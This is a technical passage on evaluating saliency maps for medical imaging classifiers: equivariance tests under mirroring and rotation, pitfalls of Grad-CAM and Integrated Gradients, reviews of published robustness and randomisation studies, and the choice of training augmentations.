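Suppose a saliency map has three rows and four columns, and the brightest cells are at the lower left. The tester mirrors the radiograph, and the new map is the exact mirror image of the first:

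$$M(x)=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\6&2&0&0\\9&3&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad M(Px)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0\\0&0&2&6\\0&0&3&9\end{pmatrix}$$

where $P$ stands for the mirror flip. This is the correct behaviour. Yet a tester who lays one map directly over the other finds no overlap between their two brightest cells, and a rank correlation of −0.65 (with tied cells sharing their average rank). Flipping the second map back first makes both measures 1.

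A faulty map that stays in the same place on the screen after the radiograph is mirrored produces the opposite results:

| Second map | Overlap, direct comparison | Rank correlation, direct | Overlap, aligned comparison | Rank correlation, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves with the image | 0 | −0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| Stays in place | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.65 |

The direct comparison therefore rejects the correct map and accepts the faulty one. This error is harder to notice when the image is rotated only slightly, because a broad patch near the centre of rotation hardly moves and the direct comparison looks reasonable.

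### Invariance and equivariance scores

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) turned these ideas into two general scores, defined for a group $G$ of transformations. A group includes doing nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in a row. The four turns by multiples of 90 degrees form a group. Tilts of up to ten degrees don't, because two ten-degree tilts can make a 20-degree one, but a tester can still average the similarity over a sample of such tilts.

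The equivariance score of a saliency map is

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(M,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{T\in G}\cos\big(M(Tx),\;T\,M(x)\big)$$

where $|G|$ is the number of transformations in the group. The cosine similarity treats each map as one long list of numbers:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two maps is 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose it because they think only the relative importance of the parts matters, not the overall scale. The invariance score also uses cosine similarity, but compares $M(Tx)$ with $M(x)$ directly.

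The average includes doing nothing, which always scores 1 unless the method is random. For the mirror flip alone, $G$ has two members, so the score is

$$\frac{1+\cos\big(M(Px),\,P\,M(x)\big)}{2}$$

The cosine between two maps without negative values can't be below 0, so their score is always at least 0.5. In the grid example, the map that stayed in place has all its evidence on the wrong side, yet it gets an equivariance score of exactly 0.5 and an invariance score of 1. Reporting the cosine for the flip itself is clearer.

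The invariance score is meant for other kinds of explanation. Some methods list the training images that influenced a prediction most, and others report whether the network has detected a concept such as "medical device". Neither answer should change when the image moves. For classifiers whose output is exactly invariant, Crabbé and van der Schaar proved the following guarantees:

| Explanation | Desired behaviour | Guarantee |
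|---|---|---|
| Maps from gradients, including Integrated Gradients | Equivariance | Holds if the transformation only rearranges pixels and leaves any baseline unchanged |
| Maps from replacing parts of the image | Equivariance | Holds under the same conditions |
| Influential training images, found through the training loss | Invariance | Always holds |
| Similar training images, found through internal features | Invariance | Holds if those features are invariant |
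| Detected concepts | Invariance | Holds if the features behind them are invariant |

Few medical classifiers are exactly invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar had to design some of their networks to be invariant, for example by joining opposite image borders so that a shifted picture wraps around instead of leaving the frame. They say the scores can still describe models that aren't exactly invariant, but even a faithful map shouldn't be expected to score exactly 1 on those models.

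### Why an invariant classifier has a gradient that mirrors

The proof for the plain gradient and the mirror flip is short. Suppose that

$$f(Px)=f(x)\quad\text{for every image }x$$

Both sides are the same function of $x$, so their gradients are equal. The gradient of the right side is $\nabla f(x)$. On the left, the chain rule gives $P^{\mathsf T}\nabla f(Px)$, because changing a pixel of $x$ changes its mirrored counterpart in $Px$. Therefore

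$$P^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla f(Px)=\nabla f(x)$$

Multiplying both sides by $P$ removes $P^{\mathsf T}$, since a flip followed by its reversal changes nothing:

$$\nabla f(Px)=P\,\nabla f(x)$$

The gradient at the mirrored image is the mirrored gradient. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values for their maps, which preserves this relation because the operation acts on each pixel separately.

A two-pixel image gives a simple example of a saliency map that moves with the image. The function $f(x)=x_1^2+x_2^2$ doesn't change when the pixels swap places. Its gradient, which serves as the saliency map, is (6, 2) at the image (3, 1) and (2, 6) at the mirrored image (1, 3).

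For another reversible linear transformation $T$, the same steps give

$$\nabla f(Tx)=(T^{-1})^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla f(x)$$

This equals $T\,\nabla f(x)$ for flips, 90-degree turns and shifts that wrap around, but generally not for a ten-degree rotation done in software. Interpolation mixes neighbouring pixels, and corners that leave the frame are lost, so the transformation may not have an inverse. Even a perfectly rotation-invariant classifier could then have a gradient map that doesn't rotate exactly with the image.

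### What Integrated Gradients needs of its baseline

Integrated Gradients also depends on a baseline image, and the guarantee holds only if the transformation leaves this image unchanged. A mirror flip leaves a black or uniformly grey baseline unchanged, but it alters an average chest radiograph because the heart is on one side.

The function $f(x)=x_1+x_2$ shows what can go wrong. It is invariant when the pixels swap places, and each pixel's attribution is simply its value minus the baseline's. The original image is again (3, 1):

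| Baseline for the original | Baseline for the mirrored image | Original map | Mirrored image's map, flipped back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

In the second row, the maps disagree even though the classifier is perfectly invariant. Mirroring the baseline along with the image fixes this, as the third row shows. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves for a variant of the method that transforming the baseline with the image restores equivariance under flips and 90-degree turns, if the classifier is invariant.

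Methods that use a set of other images as their baseline need the same care. Chapagai and colleagues computed one type of map with 50 random radiographs as background. A flip test of such a map should use the same 50 images both times, mirrored for the mirrored radiograph. With a new set each time, the maps could differ because of the new images as well as the flip.

Occlusion needs a fill colour or image that the flip leaves unchanged, and its grid of positions must also be symmetric. An 8-pixel square moving in steps of 4 across 224 pixels covers the same positions from either side. With steps of 5, the last square ends one pixel short of the border, so the squares cover slightly different anatomy in the mirrored image and the map can change without any change in the classifier.

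### Stable scores don't guarantee stable maps

The proof for the gradient requires equal scores for every possible image. A tester has only a finite set of images, and on these the scores are at best nearly equal. Let $D$ be the difference that mirroring makes to the output:

$$D(x)=f(Px)-f(x)$$

By the chain rule, the difference between the two gradient maps after alignment is the gradient of $D$. This gradient can be large even if $D$ is small everywhere. For example, if $D$ varies with the brightness $t$ of one pixel as $0.01\sin(1000t)$, the two outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but the gradients can differ by 10. Measuring $D$ on any number of test images therefore doesn't limit how much the gradient maps can differ.

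Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked a network whose predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training while its gradients lost their equivariance. They warn against assuming that a nearly invariant model will have nearly equivariant saliency maps.

Occlusion does better than gradient methods because its map consists of differences between scores, not slopes. If mirroring changes the score by at most 0.01 for the original image and for every partly covered copy, then no value in the occlusion map can change by more than 0.02 once the two maps are aligned. The tester has to check the covered copies too, but occlusion already runs the classifier on them. A difference of 0.02 hardly matters if covering a region lowers the score by 0.3, but it can change the order of the regions in a map whose largest value is 0.02.

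Grad-CAM raises a different problem, which is easiest to see in networks that average their last feature maps and then apply a single linear layer (a global-average-pooling head). DenseNet-121 is one. With $A^k$ for the feature maps, $w_k$ for their weights and $b$ for the bias, a constant that the last layer adds, the unrectified class activation map is

$$M(u,v)=\sum_k w_k A^k(u,v)$$

The logit $z$ uses the same feature maps and weights, so averaging this map over all $H\times W$ cells gives

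$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}M(u,v)=z-b$$

Grad-CAM is the positive part of this map, apart from a constant factor. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map is a spatial rearrangement of the evidence already in the score, not an independent measurement. A stable score fixes the map's mean but not its layout. These three maps all have a mean of 2 and so belong to the same logit:

$$\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

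The 2×2 maps (8, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 8) and (2, 2, 2, 2) all have a mean of 2, but the first two place all the evidence in opposite corners and the third spreads it evenly. Removing negative values further weakens the link between the logit and the heatmap. The map (10, −2, 0, 0) also has a mean of 2, but its mean rises to 2.5 when the negative value is set to zero. The mean brightness of a Grad-CAM heatmap can therefore change even when the logit doesn't.

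### Reading the two tests together

Each image falls into one of four groups, depending on whether its decision and its aligned map are stable:

| | Map stable | Map unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision stable** | The classifier may be using the same evidence in both versions. A shortcut that moves with the image, such as a side marker, gives the same result. | The classifier may have switched to other evidence, or the saliency method may be unstable. |
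| **Decision changed** | The classifier may weigh the same region differently, or the score was close to the threshold. The comparison may also have ignored a change in the map's strength. | The classifier handles the two versions differently. Its instability needs fixing before anyone interprets the maps. |

Even the top left group should be interpreted with caution. Jiao and colleagues point out that agreement between two maps doesn't prove that the predictions rest on corresponding evidence, because the maps may not be faithful.

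The top right group needs a further experiment. The tester covers the region that the first map highlights, both in the original image and at the corresponding place in the transformed image, and records how far each logit falls. The tester then repeats this for the region that the second map highlights. If covering each region lowers the logit only in the version whose map highlighted it, the classifier relies on different evidence in the two versions. If covering either region lowers the logit about equally in both versions, the classifier probably relies on the same evidence in both, and the saliency method is the likelier cause of the disagreement between the maps.

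In the bottom left group, the tester should check the maps' strength before drawing conclusions. Suppose the bias is −1, the decision threshold is a logit of 0, and mirroring lowers the logit from 1 to −0.5. The mean of the class activation map must then fall from 2 to 0.5. If every cell shrinks to a quarter of its value, the cosine similarity, rank correlation and top-region overlap are all still 1, even though the classifier has lost three quarters of its net evidence.

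Reporting the number of images in each group is best, because separate averages for decisions and maps don't show how often each combination occurs. The grouping also depends on the saliency method and the cut-off. In *When Explanations Lie*, faint noise left every prediction for one radiograph unchanged, while the correlation with the original map averaged 0.74 for the plain gradient and 0.86 for Integrated Gradients. With a cut-off of 0.8, the same image and classifier would be in the top right group for the plain gradient and the top left for Integrated Gradients.

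### Artefacts of grids, scaling and empty maps

Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to track a shift of less than one cell, so the map can seem faulty when it is shifted back and compared with the original. For a 320-pixel radiograph, the DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues trained produces a 10 by 10 grid, with cells 32 pixels wide. After an 8-pixel shift, the brightest cell may well stay the same, and undoing the shift then moves the bright patch 8 pixels from its original position. Shifts by multiples of 32 pixels avoid this mismatch. For mirror flips, the tester can compare the 10 by 10 grids directly, before software enlarges and smooths them, because smoothing makes different maps look more alike.

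Coarse maps can also be stable while leaving out what the classifier uses. *When Explanations Lie* trained a small network on radiographs with a bright square in one corner for pneumonia and in the opposite corner for normal images. The network classified all marked test images correctly, but only 67.1% of unmarked ones. For one marked image, occlusion assigned nearly all its attribution to the square, Integrated Gradients 57% and Grad-CAM 2%. The square covers 1.6% of the image, so a uniform map would have assigned it about as much as Grad-CAM did. An aligned comparison of such Grad-CAM maps could show perfect stability without revealing that the decision depends on the marker.

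Scaling each map to its own maximum hides changes in strength, so the tester should divide both maps by the same number, such as the maximum of the original map, and report the ratio of their totals. Unscaled maps also need this ratio if the similarity measure ignores scale, as rank correlation and cosine similarity do.

With rotations, software interpolates the image when turning it and the saliency map when turning it back. The resulting errors are largest for detailed gradient maps. For example, suppose a map with a single bright pixel is moved half a pixel sideways and half a pixel down with bilinear interpolation, then moved back. The bright pixel keeps only a quarter of its value, and the rest spreads over its neighbours. The cosine similarity with the original map is 0.67, although no classifier was involved. Crabbé and van der Schaar avoided such errors by leaving out 45-degree rotations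 and testing only flips and 90-degree turns.

A tester who uses small tilts can measure the loss from rotation by rotating each original map forwards and back and comparing the result with the original. A classifier's maps can't be expected to agree more closely than that. The comparison should also leave out any part of the image that was outside the frame in either version, because the filled corners have no counterpart in the original.

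When the classifier predicts that a finding is absent, the map for that finding is often nearly empty. If the logit is −4 and the bias is −1, the class activation map has a mean of −3, so most of its cells are usually negative and Grad-CAM sets them to zero. If no positive cells remain, cosine similarity and rank correlation are undefined because both involve dividing zero by zero, while SSIM between two empty maps is 1, the maximum score. If a few faint cells remain, dividing the map by its maximum turns them into a bright patch, and a tiny change in the image can move that patch anywhere in the map.

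Such maps can dominate an average. At the hospital whose images they used for training, Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 flagged 19,862 of 262,008 radiograph-finding combinations (7.6%). If a map were made for every combination, more than nine in ten would belong to findings that the classifier considered absent. The tester should base the main result on findings that the classifier flagged in the original image, analyse the others separately, and count the pairs in which one or both maps are empty. If only one map in a pair is empty, the map has changed, and dropping that pair as undefined would make the maps look more stable than they are.

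## What tests of saliency maps have found

Many published tests of "robust" or "repeatable" saliency maps in medical imaging do not transform the images. Most of these tests give the same image to two networks and compare the maps. High similarity can be good or bad, depending on what the researchers changed between the networks.

| What changes | Maps compared | What close agreement means |
|---|---|---|
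| The image | Original and transformed image, same network | The map moves with the image |
| The weights, by training again | Same image, two training runs | Both runs give similar maps |
| The weights, by replacing them with random numbers | Same image, trained and untrained network | The map hardly depends on what the network learned |
| The architecture (the arrangement of layers) | Same image, two network designs | Both designs give similar maps |

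A test of stability under transformation has to change the image, but the names of tests don't always show whether they do. *X-Beat* (2026), which classifies pictures of electrocardiograms, uses "explanation stability" for a comparison between Grad-CAM maps from a trained network and maps from one with random weights. A map that stayed nearly the same across the two networks would be faulty.

### Retrained networks and other architectures

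Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two public collections of chest radiographs, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. Besides the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, they included five variants:

- SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image.
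- Smooth Integrated Gradients does the same with Integrated Gradients.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network.
- Guided Grad-CAM combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM.
- XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients but ranks whole regions instead of single pixels.

"Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging" tested whether each map matched the location of the disease, whether it changed when the model's weights were randomised, whether two training runs gave similar maps (repeatability), and whether two architectures did (reproducibility). Every saliency method tested failed at least one of these criteria, and none of the criteria involves a transformed image.

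The repeatability test compared saliency maps from two separately trained InceptionV3 networks. The reproducibility test compared maps from InceptionV3 with maps from DenseNet-121. The table gives the average structural similarity (SSIM) of the maps. Two networks trained to outline or box the disease directly serve as an upper reference.

| Comparison | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Two training runs, best method | 0.643 (XRAI) | 0.836 (XRAI) |
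| Two training runs, worst method | 0.176 (SmoothGrad) | 0.270 (SmoothGrad) |
| Two architectures, best method | 0.487 (XRAI) | 0.754 (XRAI) |
| Two architectures, worst method | 0.169 (plain gradient) | 0.184 (SmoothGrad) |
| Two networks trained to locate the disease | 0.976 | 0.802 |

The researchers set the pass mark at 0.5 because it is the midpoint between no similarity and identity. This is hard to defend, because empty windows inflate the SSIM of sparse maps. They had a better lower reference, the average similarity between maps of different patients, but used it only for the randomisation test. Empty windows probably also make the upper reference for pneumothorax too strict, because outlines of such a small area leave most of the image empty.

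If a saliency method gives different maps when a network is retrained, that doesn't prove the method is at fault. Zech and colleagues found that retraining a chest radiograph network changed individual patients' scores widely. If two training runs rely on different evidence, faithful maps should differ, and Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the maps of two models don't have to agree. Low repeatability still matters to hospitals, because a software update could move the heatmaps on their radiographs even if overall accuracy stays the same.

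*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) applied the same four criteria to radiographs of the arm and shoulder, with abnormalities such as fractures, arthritis and metal implants. It tested all but the two "guided" methods of the original eight, and again none met all four criteria.

Agreement was measured by intersection over union (IoU), with the radiologists' average of 0.613 as the benchmark. Agreement between training runs ranged from 0.427 for SmoothGrad to 0.551 for Integrated Gradients. Between architectures, it ranged from 0.250 for SmoothGrad to 0.502 for XRAI. The best of these maps look only moderately worse than the radiologists, whereas the best pneumothorax maps looked far worse than a network trained to draw outlines. Part of this difference comes from the choice of benchmark and similarity measure, so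 the two sets of figures can't show which kind of radiograph gives more repeatable maps.

Saliency maps for vision transformers can also be made from the attention layers, which calculate how much each patch of the image contributes to the processing of every other patch. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) combined the attention from all layers, weighted by its gradient for the chosen class, into one map. On 1,000 radiographs with pneumothorax, the attention maps of two training runs had an average SSIM of 0.57, compared with 0.12 for Grad-CAM. Between architectures, the average was 0.47 for attention maps and 0.08 for Grad-CAM.

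Wollek and colleagues attribute the gap to Grad-CAM using only one layer, while attention maps use more. Grad-CAM was also designed for convolutional networks, so it may be at a disadvantage on a transformer. Their result supports choosing attention maps over Grad-CAM for this transformer, but they again changed the network rather than the image.

### A map that mirrors perfectly and explains nothing

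An edge detector is a simple program that marks places where the brightness of an image changes. For each pixel, it can subtract the left neighbour from the right one and take the absolute value:

$$E(x)_{i,j}=\left|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j-1}\right|$$

A row of six pixels with the values 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 3 gives 0, 6, 6, 5 for the four inner pixels. The mirrored row 3, 8, 8, 2, 2, 2 gives 5, 6, 6, 0, which is the first result in reverse. Mirroring swaps the two neighbours and so reverses the sign of their difference, and the absolute value removes the sign. For every image, therefore,

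$$E(Px)=P\,E(x)$$

An edge detector would get a perfect score in an aligned comparison. Its map of a chest radiograph would trace the ribs, heart and diaphragm, and a reader might well find it plausible. But the detector doesn't use the classifier $f$, so the map would be the same for a pneumonia classifier, a fracture classifier or a network that has learned nothing. A saliency method that mostly traces edges could likewise pass the mirror test.

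The weight-randomisation test can expose a saliency method whose maps depend little on what the network has learned. Arun and colleagues took the test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues found that many popular maps were insensitive to the weights or to the training labels. The tester replaces the trained weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, from the output back towards the image. After each step, the tester computes a new map of the same image and compares it with the original. Randomising all the weights removes everything the network learned about disease, so the final map should no longer resemble the original.

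Arun and colleagues set the threshold for too much resemblance at the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. A method passes if randomising the network changes the map at least as much as switching to another image does. An edge detector would fail with an SSIM of 1, because its output doesn't depend on the network.

The results on the three collections of radiographs differ considerably:

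| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia | Arm and shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Pass | Pass | Not tested |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Not tested |
| Plain gradient | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Smooth Integrated Gradients | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| XRAI | Fail | Fail | Pass |

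XRAI gave the most repeatable chest maps but failed the randomisation test on both chest collections. This is probably because it first divides the image into regions along visible boundaries, which are the same for every network. Maps from two training runs are then similar partly because they use the same regions.

The table also shows why failing the test doesn't prove that a method is faulty. Five methods failed on pneumothorax, two on pneumonia and one on the arm and shoulder. Each method works the same way on every task, so the outcome depends partly on the task. One factor in Integrated Gradients is each pixel's difference from the baseline, which comes from the image alone. With a black baseline, a metal plate in a dark image will tend to stand out whether or not the network is trained. If the trained network does rely on the plate, its map should highlight it, even if the map then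 resembles the random network's.

The result also depends on how testers compare the maps. Suppose two pixels have gradients of 3 and −3 in the trained network, and −3 and 3 in the random one. Both maps show 3 and 3 if testers take absolute values, so the method seems unaffected by the weights, but the maps disagree completely if testers keep the signs. Testers should therefore report whether they kept the signs and how they set the threshold.

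Passing the test does not prove that a saliency map is faithful to the network. Grad-CAM passed on all three collections, but in *When Explanations Lie* it gave almost no attribution to the corner square that the network relied on. The test is best used to rule out maps that have little to do with the trained network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still recommends the test for Grad-CAM, together with a check of whether removing the highlighted regions changes the model's confidence.

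### Finding the disease is a different property

Many studies judge saliency maps by localisation, which is how well a map matches the place where radiologists see the disease. They compare one map per image with a radiologist's outline or box. Testing stability means comparing two maps with each other, which doesn't require a radiologist.

A saliency map can be stable without locating the disease correctly, and the reverse is also possible. A map that always highlights the side marker can move perfectly with the image but never highlight the lung. In a patient with a large effusion, the brightest patch may move from the top of the fluid to the bottom when the image is tilted. Both patches lie inside the radiologist's outline, so both maps score perfectly when localisation is judged by the brightest pixel, even though the maps don't overlap at all after alignment.

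Arun and colleagues measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie in the diseased area, and recall is the share of the diseased area that the map highlights. The curve plots the two against each other as the brightness cut-off for counting a pixel as highlighted changes. A map of random values scores roughly the share of the image that the disease covers, so large findings look easier to locate.

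| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (Smooth Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all outlines or boxes in the training and validation images | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The second row is the most damaging result for the saliency methods. The average outline shows where the disease usually occurs and is the same for every patient, yet on pneumonia it beat every saliency method except XRAI. It would also get a perfect repeatability score, because retraining the classifier can't change it.

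For SmoothGrad and its Integrated Gradients variant, maps from a network with random weights matched the pneumonia boxes better than maps from the trained network did. On the arm and shoulder radiographs, Venkatesh and colleagues found values from 0.438 to 0.590 for the six methods and 0.816 for the average radiologist.

Maps tend to match radiologists' outlines worst for findings that are small or have a complicated shape. Grad-CAM's coarse grid explains some of this, but poor localisation can also come from the classifier. Wollek and colleagues noticed that both kinds of map they tested sometimes highlighted a chest tube instead of the pneumothorax. If the classifier was relying on the tube, a map highlighting it was faithful to the classifier even though it scored badly for localisation.

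Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured localisation and faithfulness in the same networks. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained a second version with an added penalty whenever its Grad-CAM map did not move with a transformed image, and tested both on patients not used in training.

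| Measure | Standard training | With map penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Brightest pixel lies inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total brightness inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The tests in the last three rows measure faithfulness. The insertion score measures how quickly the network's confidence rises as software restores pixels to a blank or blurred image, starting with those brightest on the map. The deletion score measures how quickly confidence falls as software removes pixels from the original image in the same order. Region removal works like deletion but removes whole patches.

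The penalty moved the maps closer to the tumours, but one faithfulness score improved by 0.05, one worsened by 0.05 and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation doesn't imply a more faithful map. Their data can't show that faithfulness stayed constant, though, because both changes are smaller than the typical variation of about 0.07 between the five groups of test patients.

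Both networks recognised about 94 to 95% of pituitary tumours, but the brightest pixel in the saliency map lay inside the tumour in only 7% of images with standard training and 13% with the penalty. Akter and colleagues mention earlier work that predicted the tumour type in this collection from parts of the image outside the tumour. The networks may have learned to do the same, in which case the brightest pixel in a faithful map should often lie outside the tumour.

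### Small image changes aimed at the map or the score

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, adjusted pixel values slightly instead of flipping or rotating the images. They used software to search for the most damaging adjustments. In the sensitivity experiment, these were meant to change the prediction but not the map, and in the robustness experiment, the map but not the prediction.

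To summarise both experiments, the researchers defined the prediction-saliency correlation (PSC). For each image $i$, they measured how far the prediction $p_i$ and the map $m_i$ had moved, and then computed the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two movements over all images:

$$\mathrm{PSC}=\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{JS}(p_i,p_i'),\;\mathrm{JS}(m_i,m_i')\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Its base-2 version runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A change in score from 0.50 to 0.52 gives a divergence of about 0.0003, and a fall from 0.67 to 0.02 gives about 0.4. A PSC of 1 means that changes in the maps are exactly proportional to changes in the predictions, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as high.

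They tested seven saliency methods on two convolutional networks that recognise five findings in CheXpert, a public collection of chest radiographs. The ranges cover all methods and both networks:

| | Sensitivity experiment | Robustness experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, originally 0.88 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.88 |
| SSIM between new and original map | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.32 to 0.54 |
| PSC | 0.02 to 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.13 |

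An AUROC near 0 means that almost every diseased patient now scored below almost every healthy one, as expected when software deliberately reverses each answer, but the maps stayed fairly similar. In the robustness experiment, the software pulled the maps towards a square in the top right corner, where there was nothing to see. The new maps resembled that square (SSIM 0.65 to 0.94) more than the original maps, and Grad-CAM maps were the least affected. A network trained on brain MRI images gave similar results in both experiments.

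The AUROC and SSIM figures are more informative than the PSC. The PSC is a correlation, so it does not depend on the size of the changes, and maps that barely change can still have a PSC of 1 if their changes are proportional to those in the predictions. It is also only useful when the predictions change by different amounts, and the robustness experiment keeps them all nearly constant. The PSC is therefore almost useless as a measure of robustness in that experiment, however much the maps change.

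Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial prototype for chest radiographs, without access to its internal workings, on images they had altered using three of their own networks. The prototype's average AUROC for four findings fell by 8.6%, while the SSIM between its saliency maps for the altered and original images stayed above 0.88. A radiologist who checked the maps would have had little warning that the scores had become less reliable.

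The prototype's maps may still have been related to its scores. If the software scaled each map to its own maximum, the maps would not have shown a uniform loss of evidence.

After practising on 150 labelled pairs, two physicians tried to pick out the altered radiograph in 270 pairs of original and altered images. The physician with 15 years of experience in chest imaging was right 121 times (44.8%), and the one with two years was right 63 times (23.3%). Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the alterations are hard to see and that experience may help.

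Guessing would give about 135 correct answers, with a 95% range of roughly 119 to 151. The experienced reader's score is consistent with guessing, but the other reader's is much too low to be explained by it. That reader may have noticed a difference and regularly mistaken the original for the altered image, or the scoring may have counted unanswered pairs as wrong. The study provides good evidence that the experienced reader couldn't identify the alterations, but not that experience makes a difference.

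These experiments show how differently a saliency map and the classifier's score can respond to the same change when someone searches for the worst case. They don't show how often this happens when a patient leans or a file is mirrored, because those changes aren't chosen to mislead the network.

### Rotated and mirrored images

Of these studies, Lago and colleagues' most directly tests saliency maps under rotation. They used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion whose exact position was known because the images were synthetic. The network was a detector, which draws boxes around lesions instead of scoring the whole image. They rotated the images by various angles, varied the simulated X-ray dose, and compared the maps by SSIM, IoU and average squared difference. All three measures fluctuated noticeably while the detector's accuracy remained stable.

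Individual detections can change even when accuracy for the whole group is stable, so some of the maps may have changed because the detections did. The two saliency methods also measure different things. Ablation-CAM switches off parts of the network and records the effect on the output. Eigen-CAM extracts the dominant pattern in the feature maps without using the output, so its map can change even if the detector's output and the evidence for it don't. Real mammograms also vary in ways that simulated ones may not, so the fluctuations may differ in size in radiographs of patients.

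Akter and colleagues show a few brain scans next to their mirrored copies. In these examples, the saliency maps of a scan and its mirrored copy agree better for the network trained with the penalty than for the standard network. They selected the examples and computed no consistency score, and they acknowledge that this leaves the penalty's effect on consistency unmeasured. The penalty is meant to increase this consistency, and the software already computes a measure of it during training, the cosine similarity between the map of the transformed image and the transformed map of the original. Reporting this similarity for the test patients would have taken little extra work.

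Rymarski and colleagues turned their liver image upside down and examined how the explanation changed. The words "the right lobe" no longer contributed to BiomedCLIP's match between the image and caption, and the numbers printed on the image became the main contributor. The phrase "multiloculated hepatic abscess" (a liver abscess with several chambers) now seemed to depend on areas outside the liver. A tester would worry about this kind of switch from anatomy to printed text, but the result comes from one image, and turning a scan upside down is a much cruder change than tilting it.

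Recent work on transformers has focused on faithfulness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared saliency methods for a breast MRI transformer by altering parts of the image, and warns that clinical plausibility isn't enough to show that a map is good. It used one dataset and one architecture with moderate accuracy, so its ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere.

None of these studies compares aligned saliency maps from original and mirrored or slightly tilted radiographs of real patients, with either a convolutional network or a transformer, and published measurements of this kind appear to be rare. Wollek and colleagues trained their transformer with random mirror flips and rotations of up to 15 degrees, and their code and images are public. Mirroring their 1,000 pneumothorax radiographs and comparing the aligned maps would show whether the attention maps that agreed best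 between training runs also flip with the image.

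## Choosing augmentations for training

Developers often choose augmentations out of habit. *The Effectiveness of Image Augmentation in Deep Learning Networks for Detecting COVID-19* (Elgendi, Nasir and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 earlier studies of COVID-19 classifiers and found that none gave a reason for using or omitting augmentation. The choice matters because augmentation can make a classifier more stable but can also teach it wrong labels.

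### The training objective

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. For an image that shows the finding, the usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the score. Without augmentation, the developer minimises the average loss over $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

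With augmentation, the software draws a random transformation $T$ from a chosen set $\mathcal{A}$ whenever it loads an image, so the objective becomes an average over transformed copies:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\ell\big(f(Tx_i),\,y_i\big)\big]$$

The label $y_i$ is the same in both formulas. Augmentation is therefore correct only if the label survives every transformation in the set.

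Training with the second formula favors correct answers on all copies, but the scores can still differ. Suppose a radiograph with pneumonia gets a logit of 4 when upright and 2 when tilted. The scores are 0.98 and 0.88, and the losses are 0.02 and 0.13. Both losses are small, so training does little to close the gap, but at a threshold of 0.9 the decision changes. This helps explain how the melanoma networks of Young and colleagues could be unstable under the kinds of transformation used to train them. A consistency penalty, covered in the next section, directly penalizes the difference between scores.

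Some developers make the transformed copies once, before training, and add them to the dataset. The network then gets the same few copies in every pass through the data. Developers can instead generate new copies during training, so that an image is, for example, rotated by a different angle in each pass. Rainio and Klén (2024) compared simple augmentations across 11 medical datasets, but Tupper and Gagné (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* that this comparison tested only copies made in advance. Its ranking of augmentations may not hold when copies are generated during training.

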